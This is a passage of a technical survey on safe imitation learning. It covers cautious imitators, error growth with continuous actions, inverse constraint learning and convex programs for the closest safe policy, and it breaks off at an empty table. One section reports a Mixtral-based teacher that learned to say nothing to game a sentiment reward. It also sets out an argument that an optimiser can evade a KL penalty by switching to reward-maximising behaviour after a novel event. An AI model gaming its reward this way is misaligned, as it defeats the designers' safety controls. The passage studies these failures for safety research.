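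In the two-corridor example, suppose the demonstrator takes the hazardous corridor 5% of the time, and the imitator has kept the true model and a false one that puts the figure at 50%. The imitator takes the safe corridor with probability 0.5, takes the hazardous one with probability 0.05, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.45. When asked, the demonstrator takes the hazardous corridor 5% of the time, so the total probability of entering the hazard is 0.05 + 0.45 · 0.05 = 0.0725. If the demonstrator never entered the hazard, the lower of the two models' probabilities for that corridor would be 0, and the imitator would never enter it, no matter how wrong the other model was.

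In general, as long as the true model is among those kept, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking. Safety therefore depends on keeping the true model and on asking less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three theorems about this:

- **Keeping the true model.** With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true model, where w is that model's prior probability.
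- **Vanishing queries.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. This forces θ towards zero. However, θ could shrink as slowly as 1/√t, in which case the imitator would never stop asking altogether.
- **Unlikely events.** If an event within the first t steps has probability p under the demonstrator, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is still among those kept has an upper bound that goes to zero with p. The bound falls slowly, as a power of log(1/p).

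The environment never has to restart, whereas DAgger's analysis assumes that the learner can restart the task any number of times. The theorem on unlikely events does, however, require the environment to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent makes four random yes-or-no choices, with probabilities that depend on the client. This gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the restaurants fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. In 20 runs of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, the imitator asked the agent 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client left. Clients make a request at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked the agent about 4% of requests. At 95% confidence, these results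 are compatible with losing a client in up to 14% of runs.

We learn much less about this example from the theorems than from the simulation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all models have the same prior probability, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about 5 in a billion, which is a strong guarantee. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative because the sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps. The same constant appears in the bound on unlikely events, so that bound is informative here only if the demonstrator is astronomically unlikely to cause the event.

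The true model must also be on the list, and α must be smaller than that model's prior probability, which is unknown. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the first condition is unrealistic in many settings, and they have no general advice on how to choose α.

### When the expert is unsafe

Like the feature-distance bound in the previous section, these bounds all start from the expert's own violation probability, so they can't guarantee that the imitator meets the limit if the expert exceeds it. If the expert only just meets the limit, they leave little room for error. For example, if the expert fails in 4% of 200-step runs and the limit is 5%, the coupling bound permits at most one wrong action in 20,000.

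The designer also has to know how safe the expert is. If the expert completes a hundred runs without a violation, and no failed runs were discarded, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the expert fails in less than about 3% of runs.

### Continuous actions

The coupling argument counts any difference between two actions as a disagreement. That makes sense for "left" and "right", but two steering angles are almost never exactly equal. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact samples to within an error of order 1/n and still be expected to miss the exact value every time. In that case ε = 1 and the coupling bound on a 200-step run is 200, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for deterministic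 experts fails for the same reason.

A bound for continuous actions has to use the size of the errors, and the damage then depends on how the system responds to them. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the damage can be severe even under assumptions that seem favourable:

- The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic.
- The system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially.
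- The learner does not know the dynamics, and it sees only the expert's runs.
- The learned policy is smooth and has no memory, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

There is a family of tasks in which the best achievable error on the expert's states is of order εₙ, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. For any learning method that returns such a policy, the family contains a task on which the policy's expected cost in use over T steps exceeds the expert's by at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ εₙ, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. For T = 200, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000.

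A second theorem shows that the learner's cost reaches a level of this order with at least some constant probability, not just in rare runs, even though the expert's cost is always zero. If the safety limit is below that level, the learner violates it with at least that probability, while the expert never does.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, which show how the expert responds to deviations in one direction but not in a second. Suppose the learner copies the expert perfectly in the first direction and responds to a deviation x in the second with the action ax. For one choice of parameters, each step multiplies this deviation by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second. The expert in each system uses the value of a that makes this factor zero. Because the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in, it has to use the same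 a for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives a factor of size 1.1875 in each system, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to almost 1 in 40 steps.

A learner that did nothing would have kept both systems stable, but it would not have imitated the expert. The expert's response in the recorded direction cancels an interaction that helps stabilise the first system, so a learner that copies this response must also respond correctly in the unrecorded direction to keep that system stable.

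If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can rise to 2ᵀ for any learner that sees only the expert's runs, even if its policy has memory or randomises in complicated ways. This result requires a number of state dimensions that grows with the logarithm of T.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more varied demonstrations can solve the problem. If the expert stabilises the system and the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, for instance because the expert adds small random movements, a cloned policy's error grows only in proportion to T. Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can then consider only policies that keep the system stable. A later section covers methods that do this.

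Other remedies change the form of the policy. Action chunking predicts several actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so their randomness can vary with the state. In simulations of one of the hard tasks, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and chunking prevented the exponential growth. As training went on, the cloned policy performed worse in use even though its prediction error fell, and random control inputs eventually did better than any of the learned policies. The remedies therefore worked in simulation on a task built to defeat simple policies, but there is no general proof that they work.

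The lower bounds describe worst cases, and some continuous tasks are much easier. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controlling a simulated two-legged walker with six continuous controls, the loss of reward did not grow with the length of the run.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers often start from an imitator and train a policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. Developers of language models use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy β, KL(π‖β) is the average, over runs of π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the run's actions under π and their probability under β. If the divergence is finite, π can never do anything that is impossible under β. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and 10 nats is just enough to make certain an event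 that happens once in 22,026 runs of β.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail when β is a learned copy of the expert. Training keeps KL(expert‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(optimiser‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(optimiser‖expert). In the two-corridor example, suppose the expert never takes the hazardous corridor and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. KL(expert‖imitator) is then about 0.01 nats. If a faulty reward favours the hazard, an optimiser with a budget of about 4.6 nats can take the hazardous corridor every time, although KL(optimiser‖expert) is then infinite.

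More training data does not necessarily close this gap. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the expert and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For each model of the expert, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then starts to maximise the reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer than the first. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the second some weight. Once the event happens, an optimiser can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour, with a one-time increase in KL divergence set by the extra length of the program. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

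One experiment tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An optimiser based on Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral teacher above this one in 88.7% of comparisons, and above a teacher with a 10-nat budget in 84.7%. The experiment shows an optimiser exploiting a simple behaviour that human teachers would rarely show. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are themselves simple, and the models were too weak to test the theory in full.

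Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance does not solve the problem. Suppose the expert never enters the hazard and the imitator matches the expert perfectly. A total variation budget of 0.05 still lets the optimiser enter the hazard 5% of the time, whereas any finite KL budget would rule it out.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator as the base policy instead. As long as the true model is among those kept, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. An optimiser's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the expert, so keeping the first within a budget keeps the second within it too. The optimiser must still be able to ask for help, because sometimes no action fits the budget. There is no known practical way to compute this imitator, even approximately.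 An ensemble of ordinary models might be a step towards one, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

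## Inferring the safety constraint from safe demonstrations

Some safety rules are easier to follow than to write down. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain on which it would flip over. A careful driver can do this without being able to express the rule as a formula over sensor readings. A policy cloned from the driver would also avoid such terrain, but only on the kind of route the driver took, so planning a different route requires the rule itself.

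Inverse constraint learning tries to recover a safety constraint from demonstrations that obey it. The result depends on whether the learner forbids all behaviour that nobody demonstrated, or only behaviour that would have been rewarded but that the experts avoided.

### The convex hull of safe policies

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take the first approach with CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). Several experts pursue different, unknown rewards but keep to the same limits. Each limit caps an expected discounted cost at a value ξ. The cost is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy π has expected cost φ · μ(π), where φ is the vector of weights and μ(π) is the policy's vector of feature expectations. The learner knows the features but not the weights, the caps or the number of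 limits.

Suppose a new policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts', μ(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ μ(πᵢ), where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1. For each hidden limit:

1. The new policy's cost is φ · μ(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ φ · μ(πᵢ), because the cost is linear in the features.
2. Every expert is safe, so φ · μ(πᵢ) ≤ ξ.
3. The new policy's cost is therefore at most Σᵢ λᵢ ξ = ξ.

All the weighted averages together form the convex hull of the experts' points. With two features and three experts, it is a triangle. In this example, the features are the discounted numbers of steps spent speeding and following too closely:

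| Policy | Speeding | Too close | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 6 | 1 | corner |
| Driver B | 1 | 5 | corner |
| Driver C | 1 | 1 | corner |
| New policy P | 3 | 2 | inside |
| New policy Q | 5 | 4 | outside |
| New policy R | 0 | 0 | outside |

P is safe because it equals 0.4 A + 0.25 B + 0.35 C. Q would be safe if, for instance, the limits were 7 for speeding and 6 for following too closely. But it would be unsafe under the single limit 4 · speeding + 5 · too close ≤ 29, because it scores 40. All three drivers satisfy that limit, so the demonstrations don't rule it out. The same argument applies to every point outside the hull, since some straight line separates it from the hull and that line could be a limit. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no set larger than the hull is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

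R never speeds or follows too closely, but it lies outside the triangle because a linear limit could set a minimum as well as a maximum. A designer who knows that doing more of either is never safer can count R as safe, along with every other policy that does no more of either than some point in the triangle.

Linear inequalities define the hull, so a standard constrained learning algorithm can maximise a new reward within it. The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so it still holds if the dynamics change, provided the costs depend on the same features in the same way.

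CoCoRL's constraints limit expected costs. If the specification instead limits the probability of a violation, a mixture that draws one expert's policy at the start of each run is still safe, because its violation probability is the average of the experts'. Other policies with the same feature expectations are not guaranteed to be safe.

### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from the experts, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, can fail to account for safety. In the two-corridor example, suppose the expert gets more reward in the hazardous corridor but must keep its probability q of going there at or below 5%. Its best policy is q = 0.05. Without the limit, this policy is optimal only if the inferred reward values both corridors equally, and then always taking the hazardous corridor (q = 1) is also optimal.

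In their own example, there are two actions and a policy may choose each at most half of the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with equal probability. For that policy to be optimal, the inferred reward must value both actions equally. Always choosing the first action and always choosing the second are then also optimal, but each breaks a limit, so neither way of breaking the tie is safe. This happens because a limit can make randomising necessary, while an MDP without limits always has a deterministic optimal policy.

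Abbeel and Ng's mixtures avoid the problem by matching the expert's feature expectations, but they cannot perform a new task. A designer also cannot always carry safety over by adding a fixed penalty to each task's reward. The coin toss is optimal only if both actions have the same reward after the penalty. If their rewards are equal in one task, their penalties must be equal too. If the second action's reward is 1 higher in another task, its penalty must also be 1 higher, so no fixed penalty makes the coin toss optimal in both tasks.

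### CoCoRL in grids and traffic

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods that learn rewards or penalties, one of which had access to the experts' true rewards. They used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and four limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently kept to the limits, and its return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the other three methods learned safe policies. CoCoRL also remained safe when the goals moved, and when the agent went from a grid with 20% random moves to one with none. These tests used exact feature expectations, so the safety result mostly confirms the theorem.

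In a harder test, a simulated car had to cross a four-way intersection. It could speed in at most 20% of steps, drive too close to another car in 20%, be off the road in 10% and be in a collision in 5%. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high returns within these limits. The reward-based policies usually avoided crashes, which also reduced reward, but violated speed and distance limits that conflicted with maximizing reward.

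An idealised imitator that picked the best of the demonstrated policies did better than CoCoRL on the original task. But it could not drive straight when every demonstration turned left or right, and it became unsafe when the other drivers were more aggressive. CoCoRL handled both changes. However, its optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stood still before the intersection and received no reward. CoCoRL was also given exactly the four features that appeared in the true limits. A designer who cannot state the rule may not know which features it depends on.

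*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by grouping the demonstrations and learning a separate reward for each group, together with hard constraints that all groups share.

### How many runs the hull needs

In practice, a learner has to estimate each expert's feature expectations from recorded runs. For d features, m limits and k experts, Lindner and colleagues state that more than

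d · ln(mk / δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs per expert are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a limit by more than ε. The power of 1 − γ in this formula is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of n independent values exceeds its expectation by ε or more. The bound is exp(−2nε² / R²), where R is the width of the range of each value. A step costs between 0 and 1, so the discounted cost of a run has a range of R = 1 / (1 − γ), which the inequality squares. The published proof leaves it unsquared. The corrected requirement is

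n ≥ ln(mk / δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

and the factor d is unnecessary. With four limits, 200 experts, γ = 0.99, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible cost (ε = 1), this gives about 48,000 runs per expert. The published formula gives about 1,900 with four features.

The hull also has to be large enough to contain good policies. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of experts needed, assuming that every expert is optimal for its own reward, all rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks. For a true safe set with 16 corners, about 1,840 experts are enough for a 95% chance that the best policy in the hull is as good as the best safe one.

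### Learning a rule about order

A cost that adds up over steps cannot in general express a rule such as "stay away from the blue area until you have reached the green one". Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn such rules as formulas in a variant of LTL for finite runs, with numerical thresholds and a robustness score like that of STL. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, assumes that the task's reward is known and alternates between two steps:

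1. Find a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the learner's own past runs as possible violate.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the formula. Add its runs to the collection and return to step 1.

The learner's early policies take rewarding shortcuts that the expert avoided, and those shortcuts are the evidence for the hidden rule.

Step 1 uses a genetic algorithm. Each formula is a tree with logical operators at the branches and comparisons such as "distance to red > θ" at the leaves. The algorithm swaps subtrees between high-scoring formulas and randomly inserts, replaces or removes parts, while a numerical optimiser fits the thresholds. A formula's score is the share of the learner's runs that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it, with a deduction for length.

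In step 2, the policy's actions must depend on what has already happened in the run, so Cho and colleagues convert the formula into a finite automaton, a machine whose state records progress through the rule, and include that state in the policy's input. The cost of a violation is known only at the end of a run, so they spread it evenly over all the steps. Training then uses an adjustable penalty for violations, so the policy is not guaranteed to satisfy even the learned formula.

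In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green. From 20 demonstrations, the method found a formula with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. These are close to the true values, but the learned formula puts the rule about red inside the "until", so a run that starts in the green area satisfies the formula immediately and may enter red afterwards.

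To measure such differences, Cho and colleagues took 1,000 runs that satisfied a learned formula and counted how many broke the true rule:

| Task | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Press a roller on the floor only between two points | 0% |
| Insert a peg while keeping it in contact with the hole | 11.2% |

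Even a controller that provably satisfied the learned formula could therefore break the intended rule.

Violations were more frequent when the policies could also break the learned formula. The demonstrations of the peg task used holes tilted by up to 10°. On holes tilted by 45° or 90°, the policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs, though usually by small amounts. In new environments, each of the five comparison methods, two of which imitate without a safety constraint, broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception. One of the two imitators broke them less often on the roller task, where it often got stuck at the start. Cho and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert pegs at three new angles, which took about four hours per angle.

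### What a proof adds to a learned formula

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) shows what a designer who writes the safety formula by hand can guarantee after learning the task from demonstrations. The learning algorithm starts with an automaton that accepts exactly the demonstrated runs, then repeatedly merges similar states so that the automaton also accepts runs nobody demonstrated.

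Merging states of the learned automaton can make it accept unsafe runs. To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues convert the safety formula into a second automaton, label each learned state with the corresponding state of the safety automaton, and merge only states with the same label. They prove that if every demonstration obeys the safety formula, so does every run that the final automaton accepts.

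They then model the robot and its surroundings as the two players in a turn-based game. An algorithm computes a strategy that completes the learned task whatever the other player does, if such a strategy exists. In 1,000 simulated games with a moving target and random opponents, the robot completed the task every time. Computing the possible trade-offs between energy and the demonstrators' preferences took about 18 minutes for a game with 585,721 transitions.

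The proof covers the task that the algorithm learned, which may differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. In one test, a robot had to reach a charging station, and if it got wet it had to dry off on a carpet first. From five demonstrations, the algorithm learned both requirements. It also learned an unintended rule that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, because this happened in every demonstration that included the carpet. With a setting that merged states more aggressively, the algorithm lost the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a charger. Adding a handwritten formula for drying restored the rule.

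### Rules that leave no trace

Demonstrations can also fail to reveal a rule because the expert never had a reason to break it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal run under a constraint must satisfy. In these conditions, each constraint has a multiplier that measures how strongly it limits the reward, and the multiplier is zero wherever the run does not touch the limit. If a road keeps a driver 20 metres from a cliff, the driver's behaviour is equally optimal whether the required distance is 1 metre, 15 metres or zero.

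Zhang and colleagues generate unsafe examples without anyone having to demonstrate unsafe behaviour. They learn the local dynamics from the demonstrations, simulate nearby runs that would earn more reward, and treat these as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data. But it still depends on the forbidden behaviour earning more reward than the demonstrations.

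The search in Cho and colleagues' method has the same limitation. If none of the learner's runs breaks a rule, adding that rule only makes the formula longer and lowers its score. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that methods in this field look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Such a set omits rules that the demonstrations do not require.

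In the two-corridor example, both routes take the same time, so an expert rewarded only for speed has no reason to enter the hazard. Runs through the safe corridor, however many there are, are consistent with both a strict ban on the hazard and no rule at all. If the next task puts something valuable in the hazardous corridor, a learner with the smallest set of constraints goes there every time. CoCoRL, given the hazard as a feature, would keep to the safe corridor, but it would also avoid the other corridor if that corridor were harmless.

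The learned constraint can also forbid more states than the true one. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a tree and cannot steer away, it has not crashed yet, but it will. A safe expert avoids both the tree and every state from which a crash is inevitable, so Qadri and colleagues prove that a learner cannot determine from safe demonstrations whether the constraint forbids only hitting the tree or those earlier states as well. They also prove that the learner recovers the larger set of forbidden states under idealised assumptions, including that the expert visits every state from which it can still avoid failure.

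That region depends on the expert's vehicle. With brakes twice as strong, the car would need only 5 metres to stop, and a constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes would be needlessly strict. In a simulation with about 200 navigation tasks around a circular obstacle, the learned forbidden region was larger for a less agile vehicle than for an agile one. Transferring the larger region to the agile vehicle makes the policy overcautious or, in the worst case, leaves no permitted policy.

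### Asking about disputed runs

Someone who cannot write a formula may still be able to judge whether a described run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such judgements to choose between formulas that fit the same data. The algorithm lists all such formulas up to a given size and finds a run that satisfies one but not another, which a person then labels. Each label eliminates at least one formula, and nobody has to carry out an unsafe run.

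In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula required only that a delivery follow each pickup. The learner proposed a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. That run was rejected, which eliminated the candidate.

Roy and Huang prove that comparing all the candidates identifies a formula with the same meaning as the intended one, if the intended formula is among the candidates and every answer is correct. They tested this on 36 formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates and a program answering in place of the person. The learner identified every formula. After an initial ten labelled runs, it needed 6.2 questions on average, or 2.5 when it could ask only about runs that were possible in the environment.

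When an exhaustive comparison is impractical, they also test the final formula on fresh random runs. If it classifies all 299 runs in such a test correctly, the designer can be 95% confident that it is wrong about at most 1% of runs from the same distribution. This gives only limited assurance of safety, because any remaining errors may all be on rare and dangerous runs.

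## Computing the closest policy that meets the specification

If a task has a finite model with known transition probabilities, a designer can compute whether any policy is both safe and ε-close to the expert. If none is, the same computation finds the safe policy closest to the expert. The method relies on the feature expectations and the violation probability both being linear in the occupancy measure.

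### Recording time and violations in the state

An ordinary occupancy measure shows how often a policy visits unsafe states, but not what fraction of its runs visit one. Adding the time step t and a flag b to the state solves this. The flag is 0 until the run enters an unsafe state and 1 from then on, so a run has broken the specification by the deadline T exactly when b = 1 at step T. For a rule about order, such as "avoid blue until green", the state of the formula's automaton replaces the flag.

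Let yₜ(s, b, a) be the probability that the run is in state s with flag b at step t and takes action a there. The closest safe policy solves this problem:

minimise ‖ Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ᵦ,ₐ φ(s) yₜ(s, b, a) − μ_E ‖

subject to

- Σₐ y₀(s, b, a) = the probability of starting in s with flag b
- Σₐ yₜ₊₁(s′, b′, a) = Σₛ,ᵦ,ₐ P(s′, b′ | s, b, a) yₜ(s, b, a)
- Σₛ,ₐ y_T(s, 1, a) ≤ p
- yₜ(s, b, a) ≥ 0

The first two constraints, called flow constraints, require the probability of being in each state to equal the probability of arriving there. The third limits the violation probability to p. All the constraints are linear and the distance is convex, so this is a convex program, and a solver can find its global minimum. If the features still count after the deadline, one ordinary discounted occupancy measure covers all later steps, since violations no longer matter then.

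In state s with flag b at step t, the policy obtained from the solution takes action a with probability yₜ(s, b, a) / Σₐ′ yₜ(s, b, a′). *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers policies the same way from a finite-horizon occupancy measure.

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) points out that the problem is not convex in the policy itself. If a violation requires a risky action at two steps in a row, its probability is the product of two action probabilities in the policy, but a single entry of y.

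The demonstrations affect the computation only through μ_E. An error of η in estimating μ_E changes the distance to the true expert by at most η and does not affect the safety constraint. Too few demonstrations can therefore make the policy less like the expert, but it will still satisfy the safety constraint in the model.

### Solving the two-corridor example

Suppose the expert takes the hazardous corridor 30% of the time and the limit is 10%. The hazard is one of the features, so the distance from the expert is 0.9 · |q − 0.3|.

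| Policy | Probability of the hazard, q | Distance from the expert | Meets the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (unconstrained imitation) | 0.30 | 0 | no |
| Safest policy within 0.1 of the expert | 0.189 | 0.10 | no |
| Closest safe policy | 0.10 | 0.18 | yes |
| Closest safe deterministic policy | 0 | 0.27 | yes |

No policy is both safe and 0.1-close. Keeping ε = 0.1 requires a limit of at least 18.9%, and keeping the 10% limit requires a distance of 0.18. For an expert with q = 0.5, the closest safe policy is still q = 0.1, at a distance of 0.36.

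Deterministic policies do worse here because the only safe one never enters the hazard. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) notes that deterministic policies are not sufficient in general for constrained problems. However, a controller can reach the optimum with simple randomisation, by drawing one of at most k + 2 deterministic policies at the start of each run, where k is the number of features. This works because the feature expectations and violation probability of any policy form a point in k + 1 dimensions, and all these points lie in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points. In the example, the controller draws the policy that always takes the safe corridor with probability 0.9, and the policy that always takes the hazardous one with probability 0.1.

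A designer may not want this solution. Both corridors reach the goal in the same time, so the robot enters the hazard in a tenth of its runs only to resemble the expert. The distance should include only behaviour worth copying. If the designer leaves the hazard out of the distance but keeps it in the constraint, every q up to 0.1 is equally close to the expert, and the designer can choose q = 0.

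### The price of safety

Let d(p) be the smallest distance from the expert that a safe policy can achieve when the limit is p. In the two-corridor example, d(p) = 0.9 · (0.3 − p) for limits below 30%, so lowering the limit by one percentage point increases the distance by 0.009.

The minimum distance from the expert, d(p), is generally a convex function of the violation limit p. If one policy is optimal for a 10% limit and another for a 20% limit, choosing between them at random with equal probability gives a violation probability of at most 15% and a distance no greater than the average of their two distances. Each further percentage-point reduction in the limit therefore increases the minimum distance by at least as much as the one before. Plotting d(p) shows where the distance starts to rise steeply as the limit tightens.

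*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example of such a trade-off between two targets. One action reaches only the first target, with probability 0.6. Another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8. A third reaches each target with probability 0.5. Switching from the first action to the third lowers the probability of reaching the first target by 10 percentage points and raises that of reaching the second by 50. Switching from the third action to the second lowers the former by another 50 points but raises the latter by only 30.

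Etessami and colleagues prove that linear programming can decide whether some policy satisfies several LTL formulas with given probabilities, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The number of corners on the exact trade-off curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but they can approximate the curve to any fixed precision in polynomial time.

Zhou and Li's eight-by-eight grid, with five actions and a 64-step deadline, gives a program with about 42,000 variables. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) reports solving problems of about this size on a laptop. The task was to minimise a cost while keeping the occupancy measure within a fixed distance of a reference, which could be an expert's. With 5,000 states and 10 actions, a commercial solver took 97 seconds when each action led to few possible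 next states, and ran out of memory when it led to many. The paper's algorithm took about 10 seconds in both cases, with slightly worse solutions. It alternates between solving an MDP without the extra constraints and moving the result to the nearest point that satisfies them.

### Policies that need a memory

The flag is used for accounting, and it is also part of the policy's input. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) shows why with a five-state example. The agent must reach a goal as often as possible while visiting a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. Half of the runs start in a state with two actions. One leads irreversibly to the goal, and the other reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. After visiting the checkpoint, the run returns to this starting state. The other half of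 the runs start in a state where the agent must choose between the goal and a checkpoint.

In the first starting state, the best policy keeps trying to reach the checkpoint and then goes to the goal. In the second, it chooses the goal with probability 0.2. It reaches the goal in 60% of runs and a checkpoint in 90%. A policy based only on the current state cannot account for whether it has already visited the checkpoint.

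A policy without memory can come close to 60% by rarely choosing the goal. If it chooses the goal with probability 0.001 at each attempt, it can reach the goal in 59.5% of runs, but runs from the first starting state take over 1,000 steps on average, compared with about 12 for the policy with memory. Xuan and Wang make the problem a linear program again by adding the status of both requirements to the state.

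### When the requirements conflict

If the program has no solution, there may be no policy that meets the specification. A model checker can test for this. In other cases, safe policies exist, but none also performs the task or resembles the expert closely enough. The designer then has to decide which requirement to relax.

The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues detects such conflicts. It also computes the smallest shift of the constraints that would make the problem solvable, and a policy that violates the original constraints as little as possible. They tested it on a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, where the agent moves at random 5% of the time. The agent could keep the discounted share of its time spent in obstacle cells below 0.001, or below 0.0002 by taking a longer path. A limit of 0.00002 conflicted with a mild requirement on reaching the destination. Under the resulting policy,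 the agent avoided obstacles and tried to reach the destination only if it happened to end up nearby.

The smallest shift may relax the safety limit as well as the others. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, prevent this by ranking the constraints. Their method penalises violations of each constraint during training, and the penalty weight for the less important constraint shrinks relative to that for the more important one. If the problem is convex and the important constraint is achievable, the method converges to a policy that meets that constraint exactly, violates the other as little as possible given that, and imitates the expert as closely as these two priorities allow.

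This was tested on a simulated car. When a pedestrian steps onto the road a short distance ahead, the car may have to brake harder than its acceleration limit allows.

| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Imitation with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Imitation with both constraints ranked equally | 14% |
| Imitation with pedestrian safety ranked first | 0% |

With the acceleration limit alone, the learner was more dangerous than the expert because it could no longer brake hard enough. The 0% is a test result, not a proof. The method imposes the braking constraint at the recorded states, and training the neural network policy is a non-convex problem.

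### Other imitation methods with constraints

Several later methods also match occupancy measures under constraints. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts GAIL to MDPs with cost constraints, and *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) looks for the most random policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The second method limits expected discounted costs, so limiting the probability of a violation would require the flag or suitably chosen costs.

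Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner whose environment differs from the expert's. One of the policies they examine has the occupancy measure closest to the expert's in the original environment. In a test where every arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction, this policy still tried to repeat the expert's actions. Closeness in states and actions can therefore be the wrong target when the dynamics change. Measuring closeness with features that describe only states avoids rewarding the policy for repeating an action whose effect has changed.

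### Where convexity is lost

Including the time step makes the program large and requires a deadline. A designer may prefer a memoryless policy, which uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state. But if the features are discounted and the violation probability is not, restricting the problem to memoryless policies makes it nonconvex.

The delivery robot from the first section shows why. At each step in the aisle, it can move fast, with a 0.1 probability of falling and a 0.2 probability of docking, or slowly, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08. The only feature is "in the aisle", and γ = 0.9.

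| Policy | Probability of ever falling | Discounted steps in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
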